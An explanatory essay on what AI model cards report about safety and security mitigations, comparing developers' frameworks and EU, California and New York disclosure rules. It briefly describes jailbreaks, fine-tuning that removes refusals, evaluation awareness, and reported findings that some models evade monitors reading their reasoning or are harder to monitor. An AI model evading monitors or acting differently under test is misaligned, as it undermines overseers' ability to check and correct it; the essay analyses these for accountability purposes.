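# Safety and security mitigations in AI model cards: what to report and how to tell whether the goals were met

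## What model cards are and why their account of mitigations matters

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model. It describes what the model can do, which tests the developer ran, what risks the developer found and what it has done to reduce them. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs "system cards".

The developer writes the card about its own product and usually does most of the testing too. For the *System Card* (2026) on its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some. The developer may also get to edit what outsiders write for a card. METR (2026), a research group that tests advanced models, contributed a summary to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that November. METR says that it worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, that Anthropic then had the chance to review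 and edit it, and that METR signed off on the final text.

Customers read cards to choose between models, while researchers, journalists and regulators read them to judge whether a company has kept its promises. Attackers can read them too, which gives developers a reason to leave things out, though developers sometimes use this as an excuse.

### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019, proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and buyers of such software had no way of knowing. The proposed card therefore focused on test results reported separately for each group of people. Eight other sections covered the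 rest, from the model's basic details and intended use to caveats. The intended readers included engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

The original model card template had only one question about mitigations, in the section on ethical considerations, which was what the developer had done to reduce risk. In that section of their sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues noted that the faces belonged to celebrities but listed no mitigations. That was probably reasonable for a smile detector, but the gap is more serious for general-purpose models. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and pointed out that the original template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

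In the original paper, Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and that warning has aged better than their template. They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, whether deliberate or not, and recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

OpenAI changed what the document covered when it published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. These described the filters and usage rules around each model as well as the model itself. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI also described how outside experts had attacked the model before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and printed the model's answers from before and after safety training.

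By 2026 the cards had grown as long as books. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counted 319 pages in the card for Claude Fable 5, released in June. The September card has more than 200 pages, including a long chapter on the model's own welfare. The cards are still incomplete. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release but puts its in-depth discussion of mitigations in a separate risk report, which covers all its models, has its own schedule and is redacted for the public. Cards also go out of date, and OpenAI set up a web page for updated safety results because, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, its system cards give only the figures from launch.

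### The main kinds of mitigation

A safety mitigation is a measure that makes harm from using or running a model less likely. A safety mitigation meant to stop users from getting dangerous help is called a misuse safeguard. A security mitigation protects the model and the computers around it from theft and from unauthorised access or release.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on examples of requests it should turn down, so that it refuses a user who asks how to build a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges in its report on mitigations that this training leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. Users can get around it by rewording a request or breaking it into steps, which is one form of "jailbreak". A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets the model to answer most or all of the dangerous requests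 it should refuse. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can also undo refusal training.

A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them. The weaker model could not complete the risky ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Classifiers also flag harmless requests. Mowshowitz found the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad.

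With staged access, a developer gives different people different versions of a model, or the same version at different times. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing defensive or medical work can apply to use Mythos, for which Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards.

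Account monitoring catches what a classifier misses when it checks one message at a time. A user might ask ten questions over ten days, each harmless alone, and only a review of the whole account would show where they lead. This monitoring requires stored records, and Anthropic made thirty days' data retention a condition of using Fable 5.

Classifiers, staged access and account monitoring run on the developer's own servers. Anyone else who obtains the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without those controls and train away its refusals. Developers therefore protect the weights as well. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypts its checkpoints (saved copies of the model), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum sets organisational security aside in its report, so a reader who used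 that report's categories as a full checklist would miss it.

The remaining measures guard against the model's own conduct. Containment limits what a model can reach while it works. For example, a developer might test a coding agent on a machine with no internet connection or access to company files. Monitoring uses a second system to track what the model does with the access it has. OpenAI runs such monitoring whenever Astra uses tools in external deployment, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

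### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the model is safe even though it may have that ability. The two arguments need quite different evidence. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) draws this distinction.

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers try to get its best performance and check that it still falls short of a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's safety framework requires stronger mitigations. The framework is the company's standing policy on which abilities call for which measures. The argument fails if the testers did not get the model's best performance. A model trained to refuse may score badly on a weapons test because it declines to answer, so Anthropic takes several of its biology scores from a "helpful-only"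 version without the safety training. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort results.

The ability tests matter less for the second argument, which depends on the mitigations. Testers have to try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The argument fails if a real attacker finds a jailbreak the testers missed or steals the weights.

Until May 2025, the leading companies relied on the first argument for biological weapons risk. Four of them then switched arguments within about three months. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not announce until August that the model had dangerous abilities and needed safeguards.

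OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, reported that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the safeguards for "High" capability anyway, as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule the ability out. By then, leading models were outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. AI Lab Watch argued that the companies had never properly shown that the previous generation of models was harmless either.

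The new claim was only that the models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. To prevent this, a company had to stop extremists from getting that help through its own service and from obtaining the model's weights. AI Lab Watch reviewed what companies had published in support of both safeguards and found it uneven. On misuse, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given a reasonable outline and decent evidence. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing, not even that it used classifiers to block bad answers. xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were. On security, AI Lab Watch found the companies' claims doubtful or missing. These are one critic's judgments, but anyone can check the omissions against the companies' own documents.

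The second argument has since become routine, at least at Anthropic. The company treated both Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is covered in another of its September 2026 system cards, as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and released both with safeguards. It also says that once the mitigations for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it leaves readers with less evidence about what the model can do if the mitigations turn out to be weak.

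The first argument still appears in the same documents. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop *new* biological or chemical weapons, because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, and it makes mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Readers therefore have to check which argument the company is making for each risk.

### From threat to decision

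Where safety rests on mitigations, a list of them is not enough to judge the claim. A reader should look for six things in a card, each of which depends on the one before:

1. the threat: what harm the developer fears, and from which threat actor, described by skill, money, time and access;
2. the goal: what the mitigation is supposed to achieve, stated before anyone judges whether it did;
3. the mitigation itself;
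4. the evidence that the mitigation meets the goal;
5. the residual risk, meaning what remains once the mitigations are working;
6. the decision to release, restrict or hold back the model, with the reason.

Larch, an invented company, is about to release a model. It wants to guard against one person with a biology degree, a few thousand dollars, six months and an ordinary paid account, who wants to produce a known pathogen. Outside biologists draw up sixty questions that such a person would need answered. Larch's goal is that an attacker gets usable answers to no more than three of the sixty, and that staff close the account within a day of the first attempt. Its mitigations are refusal training, a classifier that checks the model's answers, and account monitoring.

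For evidence, Larch hires twenty biology graduates to attack the system for forty hours each. The most successful graduate gets three usable answers, so the model just passes the first part. Staff close only seventeen of the twenty accounts in time, so the second part fails. Under residual risk, Larch records the three accounts it missed and admits that it tested nobody who shared jailbreaks with others or had stolen the weights. It decides to release the model with advanced biology switched off until the monitoring passes a new test.

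An outsider can now dispute specific parts of Larch's account, for example by pointing out that forty hours is a poor substitute for six months. If Larch had written only that it had "robust safeguards against biological misuse", the outsider would have had nothing to test. xAI left readers in roughly that position by not explaining its filters.

Real cards tend to cover some of the six better than others. In the September card, Anthropic carefully describes the threat, which is that people with, say, an undergraduate science degree get significant help towards a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It then lists its protections in one sentence. These include real-time classifiers, access controls for exempted users, a bug bounty (payments to people who report flaws), rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. It judges the remaining risk "low, but still not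 negligible", and releases Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The evidence is harder to find, because the tests in the biology chapter measure what the model can do, and Anthropic refers readers to its risk report for the reasoning behind the "low" rating.

Vague thresholds cause a similar problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have crossed it. When a company has not set a standard in advance, readers cannot easily tell whether a result met it or the company decided to accept the result anyway.

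People who agree that all six should exist disagree about who should see them. Some would show regulators everything and the public a summary, as the EU's Code of Practice broadly does. Others want a public card detailed enough for outsiders to check the claim, a full safety case (a structured argument with evidence for each step), or independent auditors who examine the private evidence on everyone else's behalf.

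## How developers state the goals of their mitigations

Someone outside the company can check whether a developer has met a mitigation goal if the goal names a threat actor and a harm, sets a measurable limit and a time period, and states its scope, including what it leaves out.

### Making a goal checkable

Suppose the invented company Larch also sells a coding assistant, and says in its model card that "our model is well protected against use in cybercrime." No test could show this claim to be false. Larch can fix the sentence one part at a time.

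1. **Threat actor.** "The model is well protected against criminals with ordinary programming skills, $5,000 and several paid accounts." Testers now know whom to imitate, and a failure against a military hacking unit would not count.
2. **Harm.** "Such criminals cannot use the model to make working ransomware." Readers no longer have to wonder whether a phishing email counts.
3. **Limit.** "When we hire a hundred people to attack the model as such criminals would, no more than two end up with ransomware that locks the files on a test computer."
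4. **Period.** "Each attacker has two weeks. The limit holds for six months after release, and we repeat the test every month." Jailbreaks spread and improve, so a result from launch week is a poor guide to the fifth month.
5. **Scope.** "The goal covers our public app and our programming interface. It excludes approved security firms, which use a version with fewer safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights."

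If three attackers succeed in the fourth month, Larch has missed its goal. The monthly tests would be expensive, which is a fair reason to hire fewer attackers but not to drop the limit.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains a goal that comes close to this standard. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic counted the goal as met on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties the company had run between 20 April and 11 September.

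The goal has a date, a scope and a standard for success, so outsiders can challenge specific parts of it. For instance, the bounties in the comparison targeted biological classifiers, although the goal had covered chemical weapons too. Anthropic would also judge for itself whose findings were "more substantial in aggregate". And the goal concerns how well Anthropic tests its safeguards, not how often attackers get past them.

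### How the main frameworks word their misuse goals

To state a goal in a safety framework, a developer usually sets a capability threshold and then describes how far its mitigations must reduce the resulting risk. The threshold tends to be much more precise than the description of the required risk reduction.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), follows this pattern. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems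 and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step, as Campus Technology reported of GPT-6 Astra.

The second half of OpenAI's goal is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Safeguards for a High model must do this before release, and those for a Critical model must also do it during development. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards meet the standard after reading a report on the routes to harm, the measured effect of each mitigation and the residual risk. That report would answer many of an outsider's questions, but the group is internal to OpenAI.

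Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is the ability to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred top specialists. These weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

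The policy's standard for CB-1 is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting. It commits more firmly to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its "Constitutional Classifiers", the system it built to block requests for help causing such a catastrophe.

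The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself is wider for CB-2 than for CB-1. It recommends that the whole industry make even well-resourced groups unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Anthropic itself plans to extend its CB-1 protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Unlike for CB-1, it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation.

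The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity is one of the two areas in which Fable has strong safeguards. Anthropic covers them in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's AI transparency law, SB 53. That framework also covers radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Readers need both documents to see all of Anthropic's goals.

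A model reaches the first threshold for weapons of mass destruction in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company's mitigations must keep residual risk "at acceptable levels". That wording appears in a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

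Meta describes its threat actors well. In one of its scenarios, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill carries out complex laboratory work. But its thresholds depend on how far AI would "uniquely enable" a scenario, without a fixed date for comparison, so a model could fall back below a threshold simply because other products now offer the same help. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold does so by using the AI available in 2023.

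xAI is the only one of the five companies to put a number on the safeguards themselves. In its framework of August 2025, the condition for deployment is that the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Anyone who has the queries can check that. It is still a weak goal, because an attacker who gets one answer in twenty-five can keep asking. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not linked its mitigations to its thresholds. Even so, xAI had published a framework, and the institute could find none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

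### Goals for the model's own conduct

Goals for how the model itself behaves are harder to write, because the developer has to imagine the model as a threat actor that may know when someone is testing it. Anthropic's standard requires a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, but no test can observe a change in those odds.

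Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks the argument into smaller claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment (broadly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely" to exist undetected. Another is that if it did exist, the mitigations would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Separate claims are more useful than a single verdict because a critic can challenge them one at a time. But one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one in twenty and another may take it to mean one in a thousand, and neither could show that Anthropic was wrong.

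OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards against a misaligned model but applies the same "sufficiently minimize" standard. Google DeepMind has a set of thresholds for misalignment. METR lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. xAI again sets a numerical limit, requiring the model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

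The table shows how the goals score against the five parts. A developer gets credit for naming an actor or a harm even if it does so only in the threshold.

| Goal | Threat actor | Harm | Measurable limit | Period | Scope and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misuse (April 2025) | Yes: novices or experts | Yes: known or new weapons | No: "sufficiently minimize" | Partly: before release, or during development | Partly: by risk category |
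| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | Yes: individuals and small teams | Yes: catastrophic attack | No: "significantly more likely" | Partly: continuous | Yes: product use and stolen weights |
| Anthropic, conduct (July 2026) | Yes: the model | Partly: higher odds of later catastrophe | No | Partly: continuous | Partly: high-stakes settings |
| Google DeepMind, misuse (September 2025) | Yes: low to medium resources | Partly: "severe scale" | No: "acceptable levels" | Partly: reviews before and after release | Partly: reference scenarios |
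| Meta, misuse (July 2025) | Yes: by skill and group size | Yes: listed scenarios | No | No | Yes: cyber, chemical and biological only |
| xAI, misuse (August 2025) | No | Partly: restricted topics | Yes: under 1 in 20 | No | Partly: restricted queries |
| xAI, conduct (August 2025) | Yes: the model | Partly: dishonesty | Yes: under 1 in 2 | No | Partly: one public test |

Only one company sets a limit on the attacker's success, and it does not describe the attacker, though other companies do so carefully. Developers can be exact when describing a danger, but they rarely are when describing the protection against it. For its threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic defines a doubling of progress with a worked example: if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a doubled pace would bring about an 81-fold one. The EU's Code of Practice may reinforce this habit, because it requires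 signatories to define measurable tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do.

### What comparative claims tell a reader

Many cards give a comparison instead of a limit. In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI wrote that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this claim and reports several other findings from the card. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against people copying its models by training on their answers. But it also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting what they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

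"Strongest yet" may still be true of the safeguards as a whole. Readers can infer from it that OpenAI has added protections and is willing to be held to that, but not how often an attacker succeeds. These are also the most capable models OpenAI has released for cybersecurity tasks, so the safeguards have more potential harm to prevent. If the models' capabilities improve faster than the safeguards, the risk can grow even though the safeguards are better than before.

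Other comparisons claim that safeguards are about equal. Anthropic called those on Claude Opus 5.5 "comparably robust", released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, and described the cyber safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 as similar to those on the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8. These comparisons are useful to anyone who has seen the older safeguards tested, but they don't prove that the new ones work, because a model's own refusals are part of its protection and change with every model. Attackers have also had longer to study safeguards carried over from older models.

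A reader who wants an absolute standard has to follow these comparisons back from card to card. Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low risk. Mowshowitz quotes the verdict in *Claude Opus 5*: "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The label stayed the same even though the risk had risen. Several such increases could add up to a large one that no single card shows.

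A ratio has the same weakness even when it comes from a large test. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result would be reassuring if Sol had drawn ten flags, but not if it had drawn ten thousand. OpenAI also says Astra is harder to monitor, so part of the drop could be behaviour that the monitor missed.

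A comparison with an older model can show that a goal was met if the older model met a stated goal, the developer repeats the same test, and neither the model's abilities nor attackers' methods have advanced since. Developers seldom show that all three conditions hold. Anthropic's promise to match its first Constitutional Classifiers does name a fixed baseline, so an outsider with access to both systems could run the comparison.

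### Why developers keep the wording flexible

Developers give serious reasons for avoiding fixed limits on how often attacks succeed. A company that promised in January to keep the attack success rate at 2% could break that promise in March, through no fault of its own, because attackers had invented new methods. A fixed limit might also encourage the company to defend against the attacks in the test and neglect others.

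Measurement is also immature. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on similar grounds in a passage quoted by METR. These arguments are stronger for a model's own conduct than for misuse. Nobody knows how to measure the odds that a model will commit sabotage, but companies already pay people to attack their classifiers and could state beforehand how many successful attacks they would consider too many.

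The most contested reason is what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it promises to match them. Neither promise applies in the more likely situation, where no company has a clear lead and some are careless.

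Critics reply that a company can loosen a flexible goal just before meeting it becomes burdensome. Anthropic partly accepts this danger, saying it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious merely because it cannot reach them. Its policy also argues that outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, goes further and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits.

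### How Anthropic's goals have changed

The critics' charge is easiest to test against Anthropic, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dated list of its changes, including some unflattering ones. Six matter here:

- **15 October 2024:** Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with broader standards. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, having recently missed the three-month deadline by three days. It said the short interval led to rushed tests.
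- **31 March 2025:** It added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.
- **14 May 2025:** It narrowed the group of insiders that its security standard covers, in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model.
- **24 February 2026:** It rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.
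- **26 May 2026:** It revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- **8 July 2026:** It revised the threshold for automated AI research.

The February rewrite made the largest difference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 no longer made that commitment unconditionally. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for AI research. The timing fits the critics' account, but Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross that threshold, which is when the old policy would have required a written case on misalignment risk.

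Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, narrowly sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In 2025 the upper weapons threshold concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes, and a model could cross it by "substantially accelerating existing processes". By July 2026 the threshold was broader, concerning help to any well-funded team, but harder to cross, because the model had to replace a scarce specialist. In the September system card, Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 falls short partly because its original ideas are weak. That argument is relevant to the new threshold, but it would not have settled the matter under the old one, because a model with weak ideas might still speed up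 an existing programme.

In July, Anthropic specified that the AI research threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic was already close to the threshold when it made this change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just below the threshold of two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

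On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the revised threshold, judging by what it expected of future models. The filing does not specify which models or how much acceleration, so outsiders cannot check the finding. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's written plans for this threshold did not include a pause in releases, so the company used its discretion to be stricter than those plans. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

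## The view that regulators should see everything and the public a summary

On this view, a developer should give a regulator its full account of a model's mitigations and publish a shorter version for everyone else. The EU's Code of Practice is the most complete attempt to organise disclosure this way.

One reason to give the public only a summary is that some details help attackers. If Larch published the rules of its biology filter, an attacker could see which wordings to avoid instead of finding them by trial and error while Larch watched the account. A full description would also save competitors some of the time and money it takes to build a good classifier.

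Most readers could do little with the full evidence. Suppose Larch reports that its filter catches 98% of dangerous requests. A reader would need to see the test requests to judge that figure, and Larch has good reason not to publish a list of the questions a weapon-maker would ask. A regulator can demand the list, hire biologists to review it, compare it with other companies' lists and fine Larch if the test was a sham.

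Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Customers, attackers and opposing lawyers can read a public list of a safeguard's weaknesses, so a company has a strong incentive to keep it short. It can be more open with a regulator that must keep the list secret. This is probably the strongest argument for the view, though outsiders cannot test it because they never see the private list.

### What the EU Code requires

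The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of the Code's three chapters, sets out the rules for the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance another way. When the Code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, and Meta said it would not sign.

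Under Measure 5.1, a company's safety mitigations must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning (further training). The company must also take account of how it releases the model, including the risk that attackers will retrain it if anyone can download the weights. The measure lists kinds of mitigation, for example filtering the training data and limiting access to vetted users, but sets no success rate. It leaves "sufficiently" as open as OpenAI's framework does, so any success rate has to come from the company.

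The company submits a Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.2, which covers the decision to go ahead, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. The justification must include its safety margin, which allows for the chance that tests may have missed some of the model's ability or that attackers may get round a mitigation. Suppose Larch believes that usable answers to ten of its sixty questions would put a pathogen within an attacker's reach, and sets its limit at three. Its margin is seven answers, and it has to explain why that is enough when real attackers may be better than its biology graduates.

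Measure 7.2 also requires the report to list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Larch might write that its justification would fail if someone published a universal jailbreak, or if Larch connected the model to a service that orders laboratory supplies. Outsiders would find this list more useful than almost anything else in the report, because the company has named in advance the events that would invalidate its case.

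As evidence, Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe all its safety mitigations, how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and their limitations. One example of a limitation in the Code is that training a model on samples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

The company must also compare the risk with its mitigations in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. If Larch's attackers got fifty usable answers from the unprotected model and three from the version on sale, the low score is due to the safeguards. If they got only four from the unprotected model, the score is low because the model is bad at biology, and the safeguards do very little. Readers couldn't tell these cases apart from a report that gave only the final score of three.

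The same measure requires all the test results that bear on the risk, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the company from picking the five most flattering examples. The measure also covers the Security Goal and the defences meant to meet it.

Under Measure 7.4, companies also include any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A company that used no outside evaluator must show that it qualified for an exemption. Including a report does not mean the company endorses it. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, which gives them a stronger position than METR had with its contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card.

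Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool or a better test. For its most capable models, the company must also send a new version every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Each update must list what changed and why.

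Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office receives the report by the day the model goes on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It may deliver the report up to fifteen business days late if it immediately sends the justification from Measure 7.2 and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The Office could then be reading the test results three weeks after the public started using the model. The release doesn't have to wait for the Office's approval, so the Office may see the results too late to prevent a bad release.

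The public gets far less information, because Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company initially decides. The summary must contain "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment's results and of the mitigations. The company removes anything that would weaken a mitigation or expose sensitive commercial information, and it does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". CSET criticised this arrangement for significantly reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices.

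A company could therefore meet Measure 10.2 without telling the public its safety margin, the conditions that would defeat its argument or the known limits of its safeguards. xAI's unexplained mention of "filters" would arguably count as a high-level description.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 puts less weight on the regulator. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a crime by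 an unsupervised model or a model evading control.

With each new model, the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the "other steps" it took under its framework. It can include all of these in a system card. Only the "other steps" category covers the mitigations for a particular model, and the company need not publish a goal, a failure rate or a list of weaknesses.

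The state does not routinely receive these details either. California's Office of Emergency Services gets reports of critical incidents and summaries of each company's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's Model Report. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft would have made the internal-use assessments public. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

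New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's SB 53 word for word, with some useful differences. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. It must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with fifteen days in California. The law also creates an office, funded by the companies, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may add reporting or publication requirements, which could bring New York closer to the EU's system without a new law.

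| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public receives | A summary, where "necessary" | The framework, and summaries of each new model's risk assessments | As in California, with a framework "in detail" |
| Regulator receives | The full Model Report | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | As in California, plus ownership and contact details |
| Allowed redactions in public text | Whatever would weaken mitigations or expose sensitive commercial information | What is necessary for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | As in California |
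| Must the company explain redactions? | Not under Measure 10.2 | Yes | Yes |
| False or misleading statements | No separate rule in Measure 10.2 | Illegal if material, unless made reasonably and in good faith | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of yearly sales, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The redaction rules in the American laws are better for readers. A company that blacks out part of a published document must describe the kind of information it removed and its reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing and dispute whether it should be, while readers of an EU summary may not know that anything was left out.

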